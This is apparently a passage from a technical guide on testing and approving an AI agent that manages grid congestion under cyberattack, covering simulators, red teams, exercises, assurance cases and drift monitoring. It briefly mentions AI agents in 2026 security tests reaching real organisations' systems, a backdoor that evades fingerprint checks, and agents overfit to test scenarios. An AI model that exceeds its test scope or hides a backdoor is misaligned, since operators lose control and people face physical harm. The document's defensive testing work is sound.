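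Tests can also make an agent look worse than it is. An attacker allowed to set each reading independently can find combinations that state estimation would flag. Testers can detect this by running every successful attack through the operator's bad-data test. If 180 of 200 successful attacks raise an alarm, the total of 200 overstates the agent's exposure to hidden attacks. The 180 still need attention, because an alarm helps only if the fallback takes over in time. Reporting how far each reading moved also helps. *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control* gives the share of altered measurements that reached the maximum allowed change, which shows whether an attack depended on pushing many meters to the limit at once, something an intruder in one substation couldn't do.

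Agents tuned to the test scenarios score lower on new ones. In the 2020 competition, teams could submit agents repeatedly and see their scores on one set of scenarios, but the final ranking used a hidden set of the same kind. Most of the leading teams scored about the same on both, but one team that had won a prize on the first set scored 10 points lower on the second.

The number of test runs can also be misleading if the runs vary little. The voltage-control study reports 50 test days, but the researchers generated them by scaling three daily load profiles up or down by up to 20%. An agent that fails only on a fourth kind of day would pass all 50. Pan and colleagues' retrained agent had no blackouts, but they ran just ten evaluation episodes of up to three days, which puts a loose bound on its failure rate. Developers can overfit to attackers as well as to scenarios, so testers should hold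 back at least one attack method that the developers have never trained against.

Finally, the simulator may leave out equipment that determines the outcome, such as protection, which is commonly omitted. By default, Grid2Op lets a line stay above its limit for two time steps, then disconnects it for at least ten more steps. Above a higher threshold, which is twice the limit in the documentation's example, it disconnects the line at once. If the example line's limit were set at 100 MW, Grid2Op would allow flows of 101 MW and 199 MW for the same ten minutes. The real line can carry 110 MW for 15 minutes, but 121 MW exceeds its short-term rating. An agent trained on the simulator's rule could learn to leave a severe overload for last because nothing happens in the first ten minutes.

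This fault can make a simulation overstate or understate the damage. When Huang and colleagues added load shedding and realistic relays to the simulated appliance attacks described earlier, most of the predicted blackout disappeared. In other cases, a relay that trips early would turn a brief overload into a cascade that the simplified model never shows. If many runs fail at exactly the same step after an overload begins, that suggests a fixed rule in the software is determining the result. Changing the allowance from two steps to one or three shows how much the results depend on it.

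Communication delay is just as easy to overlook, because most simulated agents receive every reading instantly and their commands take effect at the next step. The handover timeline in the previous section finished 48 seconds before the 15-minute limit, so one minute of delay would make it miss the limit. A simulator with five-minute steps can't represent either the margin or the delay. Testers need shorter steps for the minutes after a fault, and they should repeat the runs with different delays, such as 30, 60 and 120 seconds. If failures rise sharply between two of those values, the requirement needs to account for the delay on the operator's own network.

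Replaying a recorded disturbance checks the simulator more directly. The operator enters the conditions just before a past line failure, simulates the failure and compares the resulting flows with the meter readings. If the example line picked up 30 MW when its neighbour failed but the simulator predicts 22 MW, an agent can meet the N-1 limit in every simulated run and still break it on the real grid.

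## Testing on real equipment and in exercises

Replaying a past disturbance checks a simulator only against events that have already happened. An attack may cause new ones, and equipment may respond in ways that nobody programmed into the simulation. The manager of RADICS, a US programme on restoring power after cyberattacks, told Breaking Defense that he spent the first year working out how to measure success and grew frustrated because the laboratory simulation was incomplete. He decided that buying real grid equipment would be more cost-effective.

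Few operators can afford to test everything that way. CISA advises testing in stages, but operators still have several kinds of test to choose from. The table lists them in a sensible order for the congestion agent.

| Test | What it adds | Cost | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware-in-the-loop | Delays and quirks of real devices | Spare devices and a fast simulator; each simulated hour takes an hour | Damage to a device |
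| Cyber range | The attacker's route, and whether staff notice | A copy of the network, skilled attackers | Attack tools escape |
| Full-scale test grid | Heat, mechanical stress, real switching | Highest: land, high-voltage equipment, crews | Injury, fire, wrecked machines |
| Operation without control authority | The real grid's data | Modest, but takes months | The data link gives intruders a way in |
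| Exercise with operators | Human decisions and communication | From an afternoon to more than a year of planning | Staff confuse the exercise with a real event |

Cheaper and safer tests come first, with two exceptions. Many operators can skip the test grid if the supplier or a national laboratory has already tested the same equipment. A tabletop exercise, in which staff talk through an attack, is cheap enough to hold at the start. It may reveal that nobody knows who has authority to switch the agent off.

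### Real devices on a simulated grid

In a hardware-in-the-loop test of the example line, a computer calculates the current thousands of times a second and sends a matching signal to a real relay. If the relay trips, the computer opens the simulated breaker and recalculates the flows.

Testing on real equipment lets testers measure delays they could only assume in simulation. A command might take 20 seconds to pass through SCADA, and the generator's controller might wait another 40 seconds before changing its output. Together, those delays would push the earlier handover timeline past the 15-minute limit. A device might also ignore a second command while still carrying out the first.

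Hardware can also do better than a simulation predicts. Researchers at Sandia National Laboratories built an attack detector around an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to reproduce normal data but reproduces abnormal data poorly. It ran faster on a small dedicated computer than on an emulated one, according to T&D World's *Sandia National Laboratories’ Research Team Develop AI Algorithms to Detect Physical Issues*. One of the researchers said hardware versions are a hundred or a thousand times faster than software ones. A test in emulation could therefore reject a good detector as too slow.

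Real devices can't run faster than real time, so testers have to choose which cases to run on them. Running all 2.6 million cases in the simulation plan, at an hour each, would take 300 years. Replaying only the critical 20 minutes of the 100 worst simulated runs would take about 33 hours.

### Cyber ranges and red teams

A cyber range is an isolated copy of an organisation's computers and networks that a red team, the group that plays the attacker, can attack freely. Testers running a simulation usually just give the attacker control of two meters, but in a range the red team has to reach those meters itself. On the way, it may find a password that gives access to a second substation or a route to the computer that runs the action filter.

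A range can't reveal an attack route that its builders left out, and they could easily overlook one like the outside mobile network through which attackers reached the smaller Polish heat plant.

The National Laboratory of the Rockies (NLR) uses its ARIES Cyber Range to test AI models that detect and counter attacks on groups of solar systems, batteries and similar devices. The models come from a project led by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, with partners including Siemens and Cornell Tech. NLR says it looks for weaknesses in the models through adversarial exercises and red-team tests. In an older description, published under its former name, NREL, the laboratory announced a structured red-teaming framework and left hardware-in-the-loop tests to a second phase. These accounts show that the work is under way, but they cover methods and plans and don't report how many attacks succeeded.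 The models are defensive tools rather than grid controllers, but an attacker who misled one could still do physical harm if its countermeasures change the devices' settings.

With permission, a red team can also attack an organisation's real network. In August 2026, CISA published findings from two such tests at critical infrastructure organisations. *CISA Rolls Out Red Team Advisory to Sharpen Cyber Defense Practices* (Bennet, 2026) reports that in the first test, the red team breached several workstations, gained wider privileges and moved to other systems without the security staff noticing. In the second, staff caught and isolated the initial intrusion. The red team then continued as if it had already broken in, and staff intercepted part of that attack too.

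In some tests of the congestion agent, the red team should start inside the substation, as the threat model assumes. If the red team must always start from outside and the staff always catch it, testers won't learn how the agent behaves when a substation sends false readings.

### Test grids and a working water plant

Some effects appear only at full current. The heat in a conductor grows with the square of the current, so a test at one-hundredth of the normal current produces one ten-thousandth of the heat. Such a test can show whether the agent's commands arrive, but not whether the line sags as quickly as the engineers calculated.

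Physical tests can also persuade people who distrust calculations. In the 2007 Aurora test, researchers at Idaho National Laboratory used only remote commands to wreck a large diesel generator, which shook and gave off smoke. Many people had doubted that a cyberattack could destroy heavy machinery, and the assumptions behind a simulation would have been much easier for them to dispute than a broken generator. The test showed that such damage was possible, but not how often an attacker would succeed on a working grid.

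The same laboratory now wants to test AI on its own grid, which can run at up to 138 kilovolts. *TAIGR* (Huffman, 2025) describes the Testing for AI Grid Resilience initiative, which aims to find and reduce the risks of AI in grid management, including manipulated data and attacks on the models. By August 2025, the laboratory had held a two-day workshop where many vendors acknowledged that they had no systematic way to evaluate the risks. It had also launched AMARANTH, a project with industry partners to address concerns about AI safety and resilience. The test procedures were still to come, and participation was to be voluntary.

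Later publications have added guidance. *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (Stewart, Yockey and colleagues, 2025), written for the government office that funds AMARANTH, covers use cases, consequences and benefits. In July 2026, Idaho National Laboratory offered an online session on COGNITO, a framework that helps utilities assess AI's opportunities and risks. Neither reports an attack on an AI controller, and no such result from TAIGR or AMARANTH appears to be public. The Department of Energy's *Scaling the Grid to Power the American Economy* describes validating AI at the Idaho and ARIES sites as a goal.

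SWaT (Secure Water Treatment) is a small working plant at the Singapore University of Technology and Design that purifies water in six stages. The university released recordings of seven days of normal operation and four days that included 36 attacks. Researchers elsewhere have used them to train and compare anomaly detectors. Real pumps and tanks make the data noisier than a simple simulation would, so the comparison is more realistic. But catching one more attack raises a detector's detection rate by about 3 percentage points, so small differences between detectors mean little. Conventional controllers run the plant, so the recordings can't show how a learned controller would respond to the same attacks.

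### Live data without control

The shadow mode described earlier is also useful before the agent first takes control, because live data includes irregularities that a test grid may lack, such as meters dropping out for a minute or crews reconnecting lines in an unusual order.

The drawback is that the grid never responds to the agent's proposals. Suppose the agent proposes discharging the battery at 10 MW and the overload is still there five minutes later. It will probably propose the same thing again, and the record can't show whether the first discharge would have worked. Engineers can estimate this by simulating the action from the recorded state.

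Testers should alter a copy of the live readings and send that to the agent. They must never falsify the live readings themselves, because operators and other software rely on them. The copy should leave the control network over a one-way link, built so that nothing can travel back.

Sandia National Laboratories tested a different AI system, which controls voltage, first in simulation, then in the laboratory with real grid hardware, and then in field demonstrations at two sites in Lubbock, Texas, according to its *As data-center demand grows, Sandia advances AI controls to keep voltage steady*. The system responds to fluctuations in supply and demand, so the demonstrations are better evidence of how it handles ordinary disturbances than of how it handles attacks.

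### Restoring power while the attacker is still there

DARPA, the US military's research agency, set up RADICS in 2016 to develop tools for a black start under attack. A black start restores a dead grid without outside power. One generator powers the first substation, which powers the next, along a route called a crank path. In the RADICS drills, the attackers stayed in the system and kept disrupting the restart. Such disruption could turn a blackout of hours into one of weeks, according to BloombergQuint's *What Happens When Russian Hackers Come for the Electrical Grid*.

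Four of the seven full-scale exercises took place on Plum Island, off the coast of New York. CyberScoop reported that in November 2018, two mock utilities had to restart and synchronise their systems while contractors tried out tools for detecting anomalies. By the sixth exercise, three utilities had to restore one crank path each, connect the three paths at 13.2 kilovolts and supply critical customers while under attack, according to the Information Trust Institute's *Illinois Principal Research Scientist examines power grid restoration* (2020). The last exercise, in October 2020, ran for five days. Volunteers from power companies, several government agencies and the National Guard took part in the programme.

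The clearest published lesson concerns false information. In an account by DARPA (2021), Walter Weiss, the programme's manager, explained that a display might show that a substation has power when it doesn't. Nobody would then try to restore power to that area. The RADICS tools therefore gave responders a way to check the grid's true state. The public accounts are mostly qualitative, so they give little information about how much time the tools saved.

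The congestion agent should be off during a black start, because it was trained on a grid with at most a few lines missing and most lines are dead during a black start. An exercise could check that the operators remember to switch it off and that it doesn't resume control as soon as its readings return.

The Department of Energy has built on these drills with Liberty Eclipse, an annual exercise on the same island. Its red team uses current intelligence to design the attacks months in advance, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *On Plum Island, DOE Trains Utilities, Protection Teams to Defend the Grid*. The scenarios range from noisy, low-skilled attacks to stealthy ones with carefully engineered effects. The stealthy attacks are the most relevant to the agent, because an attacker who hides an overload wants conditions to look normal in the control room.

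### GridEx, Locked Shields and Cyber Shield

Every two years, NERC's information-sharing centre runs GridEx, an exercise in responding to cyber and physical attacks on the North American grid. More than 370 organisations took part in GridEx VIII on 18 and 19 November 2025, and a tabletop exercise followed the next day, according to the American Public Power Association (2025). The scenario was a coordinated attack by a hostile state. It included drone attacks on a nuclear plant's switchyard and a transformer station, Utility Dive reports.

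NERC published its lessons in March 2026. ThreatBeat's *Energy under threat, NERC says* lists three recommendations. Military sites and the industry should work out together how much the sites depend on the grid. Reliability coordinators should communicate better with the industry's coordinating council for large emergencies. Governments should clarify which technology utilities may legally use against drones.

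Locked Shields, which a NATO-affiliated centre in Estonia organises every year, is more technical. In April 2026, 16 teams defended a fictional country's simulated infrastructure against about 8,000 attacks in two days (CCDCOE, 2026, *World’s largest cyber defence exercise Locked Shields kicks off in Tallinn*). More than 4,000 people from 41 nations took part, and the targets included power grids, 5G networks and satellite systems. A representative of the centre said the most novel lesson was that language models had become a "massive force multiplier" for both attackers and defenders (Rozouvan, 2026, *Ukraine takes part in Locked Shields 2026 NATO cyber exercise*). This supports assuming a fast, capable attacker in the threat model.

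The US National Guard's Cyber Shield exercise in July 2026 simulated an attack on electrical infrastructure. It added physical equipment to a cyber range that simulates the grid, according to SC Media's *National Guard’s Cyber Shield exercise focuses on power sector defense* (2026). More than 1,000 people from the United States took part, along with 23 international partners. The exercise required over a year of planning and 300 support staff, according to the U.S. Army's *Cyber Shield 2026 validates Guard cyber readiness for critical infrastructure defense* (2026).

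No AI controller appears as a target in the public accounts of RADICS, Liberty Eclipse, GridEx, Locked Shields and Cyber Shield. The accounts are useful evidence of how people respond to attacks and restore power, but they aren't evidence that an AI-controlled grid would withstand an attack.

An operator can fill this gap on a small scale. *GridEx VIII* (Graham, 2025) describes GridEx-in-a-Box, a short version of the exercise for utilities with few staff, which lets planners choose from ready-made events. They could add one of their own, in which the congestion agent displays 85 MW on the example line and a crew then calls to say the line is sagging. Observers would time how long the staff take to check the secured meter and shut out the agent, and compare the result with the six minutes in the requirement. NERC's rules already require many operators to test their incident response plans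 at least every 15 months, so they could include this scenario in one of those tests.

### Keeping a test from causing harm

An attack test can injure people, damage equipment or spread beyond its intended targets. In 2026, AI agents in misconfigured security tests reached the systems of real organisations. Safeguards for these tests therefore have to work even if the attacker, the agent and the test software all behave unexpectedly.

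The first step is to isolate the test network. It should have no connection to the internet, the office network or the live control system, and none of its passwords should work anywhere else. Firewall rules alone are weaker than having no connection, because one mistake in the rules can open a route. Before each test, someone should try to reach an outside address from every machine, including over wireless links, and confirm that nothing gets through.

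Real equipment also needs hard-wired protection, such as a relay that cuts the power without relying on the network, so that no attacker in the test can change the relay's limits. According to DARPA, the miniature substations on Plum Island worked like real ones but had safeguards for the equipment and its operators. This protection may end a run early. If a relay trips at minute 14, testers can't tell whether the agent would have cleared the overload by minute 15. They should count the run as a failure and study the last minute in simulation, rather than raise the relay's limit.

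The team should write the abort rules before the test and give the power to stop it to someone with no stake in the result. On a test line, that person might stop the run in any of these cases:

- The current exceeds 115% of the continuous rating.
- An overload has lasted 12 minutes.
- The independent meter has been silent for 10 seconds.
- A crew can't be reached by radio.

The last two rules are needed because a team that can't see the equipment or reach the crew doesn't know whether they are safe. Exercises near a live control room also need a code word for real emergencies, or staff may mistake a real alarm for part of the scenario.

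Automated attackers need limits outside their own software, because they can send thousands of commands before a person reads the first. Telling a language model to stay within the test is not enough. The network should block every address not on an approved list, and a separate program should cap the number of commands and reject changes to any meter that wasn't agreed as a target. Someone should also be able to cut the power to the attacker's computer.

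Requiring a person to approve each command that moves equipment is safer still, but it slows the attacker and can make the agent look better than it is. Testers can run the same attack at full speed on simulated equipment to see how much difference the delay made. Afterwards, staff should erase the test machines and restore the settings of any borrowed device before it goes back to a live substation.

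## Deciding whether the evidence is enough

After the simulations, hardware tests and exercises, someone has to approve or reject the congestion agent. That person usually hasn't run any of the tests and has only reports from the supplier, the testers and the security staff. An assurance case organises those reports into an argument that the approver can check.

### An assurance case for the congestion agent

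An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for its intended use. It has one top claim, which depends on smaller claims, and each of those depends on evidence such as a test result. Engineers in aerospace, railways, cars and healthcare widely use assurance cases, according to *LLMs as Judges* (2025), and US regulators of medical products and road vehicles encourage them.

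A good case also lists the doubts that remain, which engineers call defeaters because each would weaken or invalidate a claim if true. In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) give the example of a claim that a drone can fly safely in the current wind, which fails if there is unexpected turbulence higher up. They warn that poor records of such doubts let people game an audit and make a system look safer than it is. From 46 papers, they derived 16 things to record, including who raised a doubt, why reviewers dismissed it, what risk remains after a fix and what should reopen the question. They have described only two case studies, so it is too early to know whether the format improves real decisions.

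For the congestion agent, the top claim might be that if an attacker controls one substation, the true flow on the example line returns to 100 MW or less within 15 minutes of any overload. The argument is that either the agent or the fallback clears the overload in time. This draft uses the faster, two-minute checks discussed earlier.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
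| The attacker can falsify only two of the six flow readings | Map of networks and passwords, red-team test | A contractor's account may open a second substation |
| The control system confirms a false reading by minute 4 (weakest link) | Simulated attacks, hardware test of the secured meter | Detection depends on a single secured meter |
| The fallback takes over by minute 6 and clears the overload by minute 12 | Timings on real devices | Generators may respond more slowly in extreme cold |
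| The control centre runs the version that the testers examined | Digital fingerprint of the weights and settings | A backdoor planted before the tests would have the same fingerprint |

Detection is the weakest part because the fallback starts only when a false reading is detected. If the secured meter is out for repair, or an attacker has stolen its signing key, nobody notices the false reading. A sag sensor with its own communication link might, unlike another thousand simulated attacks on the agent, remove the doubt about whether a false reading would be detected.

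The top claim also depends on all four supporting claims being true. An approver who is 95% sure of each supporting claim can be only about 81% sure of the top claim, if the doubts are unrelated.

### What a clean test record can support

Suppose the agent fails in an unknown share p of test episodes, and the episodes are independent. It passes one episode with probability 1 − p, and n in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after n passes, set that probability to 5%:

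(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Tjhay and colleagues ran 35 episodes. If an agent passed 35 such episodes without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate would be 8.2%, because an agent with a higher failure rate would have less than a 5% chance of passing all 35.

To find how many passes a stricter bound needs, solve for n instead:

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

For a bound of 1%, this gives 298.1, so the agent needs 299 passes without a failure. If each episode is one overload and the line has 40 overloads a year, the bounds mean the following:

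| Episodes, all passed | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a year at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 35 | 8.2% | 3.3 |
| 299 | 1% | 0.4 |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 0.04 |

After n episodes without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is roughly 3 divided by n. Showing that a system meets the requirement for random faults, which allowed failure on one day in 1,000, would take 2,995 simulated days, or more than eight years, without a failure. A single failure raises the number of episodes needed for a 1% bound from 299 to 473.

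The formula fails if the episodes vary as little as the 50 test days in the voltage-control study, or if the supplier selects the results. A version with a failure rate of 8.2% has about a 5% chance of passing all 35 episodes, so if a supplier tests 20 such versions, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes. The approver should therefore ask how many versions the supplier tested, and run the final one on scenarios that the supplier has never seen. Passes by different versions also can't be added together, so ten weekly versions with 35 passes each don't provide the same evidence as one version with 350 passes.

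Even a correctly calculated bound applies only to the mix of attackers and scenarios that the testers sampled. If the agent has a flaw that shows up in one of every 1,000 situations, 299 random tests have a 74% chance of missing it. A real attacker doesn't choose situations at random, and once they find the flaw, the failure rate becomes their success rate, which could be 100%.

The approver can therefore rely on the bound for meter faults, but for attacks the bound is less useful than knowing how long the best adaptive attacker searched, what access it had, and whether it was still finding new failures when the search ended.

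### Four possible decisions

The approver has options besides yes and no. The entries below are examples, and each level also requires the evidence for the levels listed above it.

| Decision | What the agent may do | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | Nothing | None. Refusal is the right default if there is no tested fallback or nobody can identify the installed version |
| Advice only | Propose actions to an operator | Simulated attacks, shadow mode, and an exercise in which operators catch both bad advice and missing advice |
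| Control within narrow limits | Charge or discharge the battery by up to 10 MW | A power-flow study showing that the worst permitted action is harmless, limits enforced outside the agent, and the fallback tested on real devices |
| Full closed-loop control | Change generator output and switch breakers | Two independent ways to detect a false reading, a long search by adaptive attackers, a bound of 0.1% for random faults, an independent assessment, and a year within narrow limits |

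Control within narrow limits needs a different kind of evidence from the other levels, because the approver can assume the agent is compromised and ask what it could do. Suppose the worst battery command adds 5 MW to the example line. The N-1 rule allows 90 MW on that line, so the operator must keep it at or below 85 MW beforehand for that command to be harmless. The agent could also fail to act, so the fallback must detect overloads without it.

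One argument for caution is that the operator could lose much more than it gains from giving the agent full control. Suppose that moving from narrow limits to full control saves $150,000 a year. If a misled agent could cause an outage costing at most $1 million, full control is worthwhile if the chance of that outage is below 15% a year. If the agent could start a cascade costing $20 million, the chance must be below 0.75% a year. Nobody can estimate the frequency of deliberate attacks that precisely, so it is easier to limit the damage than to show that an attack is unlikely. Caution also gives others time to find the agent's weaknesses first.

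Withholding a useful controller has drawbacks too. Xie notes that overly conservative AI may lose much of its practical value. *Smart gas grid trial delivers significant cut in methane emissions* reports that SGN, a British gas network company, cut methane leaks significantly in a trial of smarter pressure management, and that pressure never fell below the legal minimum. The project will use AI more widely in its next phase, so the trial is better evidence for the benefits of good pressure control than for those of AI. The assurance company DNV claims that energy networks have hundreds of millions of pounds tied up in AI pilots that work technically but lack the trust needed for full deployment (OGN News' *Digital trust will 'unlock' millions in stranded energy innovation capital*). DNV sells assurance meant to provide that trust, so its estimate needs independent support.

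A stronger argument against refusal is that the existing system may be just as vulnerable. An operator whose meter shows 85 MW on a line carrying 110 MW will probably do nothing either. The approver should compare the agent with today's operators and automation under the same attacks. If the false reading misleads both, refusing the agent leaves the line exposed, and the secured meter is worth buying whether or not the agent is approved.

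The evidence in the draft case justifies giving the congestion agent control within narrow limits at most. A second independent sensor would remove the main obstacle to full control, though the agent would still need the other evidence in the table.

### When old evidence stops counting

A certificate from DNV normally lasts three to five years, but each new data point that an AI system collects could invalidate it, according to Hydrocarbon Engineering's *DNV launches new recommended practices for industrial AI*. This is a real problem for a model that keeps learning. A frozen model doesn't change when it receives new data, but its surroundings do. An operator can decide in advance which changes require new tests. These rules are illustrative:

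| Change | Evidence that it invalidates | Retest rule |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | Attack results and formal proofs for the old weights | Repeat the full attack search before installation, and keep the old version ready for a rollback |
| New or moved sensors | The list of meter pairs that can hide an overload | Recalculate the list and test the detector with the real devices |
| Changed grid, such as a new line or data centre | Flow limits, starting conditions, fallback timings | Repeat the tests for every line whose flow changes by more than 5 MW |
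| New supplier | Records of where the model and its data came from | Treat the agent as a new system and start in shadow mode |
| Newly published attack | The claim that the test attackers were strong enough | Adapt the attack to the agent within 30 days, and allow advice only if that deadline passes |
| More capable attackers | The access and search effort assumed in the threat model | Each year and after major incidents, repeat the tests with one more substation and ten times the search effort |

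The change-management procedure won't flag a newly published attack or an improvement in attackers' abilities, because the organisation didn't make either change. Someone has to be responsible for following incident reports and research. Gohar and colleagues also point out that monitoring systems which reopen a case automatically depend on triggers that someone specified in advance. An annual review gives people a chance to notice changes that the triggers don't cover.

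### Telling drift from tampering

A model drifts when it becomes less accurate because the world no longer resembles its training data. New solar panels might change the flows around the example line, for instance, so that the agent's usual remedies work less well. CISA recommends monitoring for both drift and manipulation, and suggests statistical process control, which raises an alarm when a value moves outside its normal range. An alarm of this kind shows that something has changed but doesn't identify the cause. The operator needs further checks for that:

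| Check | Suggests drift | Suggests tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Fingerprint of the weights and settings | Unchanged | Changed without an approved update |
| Answers to a stored set of old inputs | Same as before | Different |
| Displayed flow compared with the secured meter | Still agree | Move apart |
| Location | Many sites, with a known physical cause | Meters that share a substation or password |
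| Timing | Follows the season or a construction date | Coincides with line failures |

The stored inputs provide an especially clear test of a frozen model that involves no randomness. Changes in weather or demand can't affect its outputs on last year's inputs, so a different output means that someone or something has changed the software.

A patient attacker can imitate meter drift by falsifying readings gradually. Suppose an attacker spreads a 25 MW falsification evenly over three weeks, adding about 0.004 MW per reading. If the two meters each have a typical random error of 1 MW, that step is too small to see in any single comparison. But the average of a day's 288 comparisons normally varies by only about 0.08 MW, so the operator could set an alarm at 0.25 MW, and the attack would shift the first day's average by about 0.6 MW. Real meter errors are less independent than this calculation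 assumes, so the operator should use past records to set the alarm.

Some cases remain ambiguous. A worn meter's readings diverge from the secured meter's, just as a tampered meter's would. An attacker who switches customers' equipment on and off produces accurate readings that look like drift. A backdoor present from the start passes every check in the table until its trigger appears.

Operators usually correct drift by retraining on recent data, and CISA advises them to keep refining models this way. But if tampering caused the change, that data is as suspect as data from any other intrusion, so the operator should postpone retraining and reduce the agent's authority by one level until someone has explained the change.

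### Independent assessment in practice

SGN's project is a current example of outside assessment. Its machine-learning software produces pressure schedules that the network's regulating stations will apply automatically. DNV's *Data-driven algorithms optimize gas pressure, detect faults, and enable low-carbon injection* describes how the company assesses the software against safety rules, security of supply and AI policies. DNV checks claims about each component against evidence from the project partners. It also chairs the formal hazard study, in which specialists examine what could go wrong in each proposed field trial. The project has about £6.1 million in public innovation funding and runs until 31 December 2026, according to Ofgem's *Intelligent Gas Grid Project Direction Change Request* (2026).

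This is more scrutiny than a supplier's own tests would provide. But the partners supply the evidence, and DNV helps with the field trials and data collection, so it is partly assessing work it took part in. DNV's description also doesn't mention tests under attack.

Nuclear regulators keep advice and approval more separate. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) ran a sandbox, a set of workshops where regulators and companies worked through possible uses of AI before anyone applied for approval. ONR (2026) says more than 20 people from ten organisations discussed four examples from the industry. ONR's resulting report, *Regulatory sandboxing*, is not a formal regulatory position, and an independent team will assess any real application. According to an ONR funding proposal, the method for two test cases is to grade each use by how the AI could fail and what the consequences would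 be, then draft a mock safety case that concentrates on claims and arguments.

*OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (Nuclear News, 2026) reports that the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency has run a similar exercise with international participants, using AI that monitors nuclear plants in real time. Such exercises let regulators and companies discover early where they disagree about evidence, but they don't count as approval to use a system.

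Electricity grids have no established equivalent. Xie finds no universally accepted certification framework for AI in power-system operation, and CISA says international AI standards are mostly designed for office IT. CISA also lets operators accept proof that the vendor has audited its own security, which is weaker than an outside assessment.

An operator can arrange a stronger assessment by contract. The assessor should receive the frozen version of the whole system, choose the attacks, collect the logs directly and report to the approver instead of the project team. The assessor's fee should not depend on the result.

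The contract should also cover the connections between components. DNV uses modular claims so that each company can assure its own part. For the congestion agent, the manufacturer might show that the meter signs readings correctly, and the supplier might show that the agent copes with two false readings if it also has a true one. The line could still overheat even if both claims are correct, because the true reading travels through the substation that the attacker controls. The assessor has to test whether the true reading reaches the agent during an attack.
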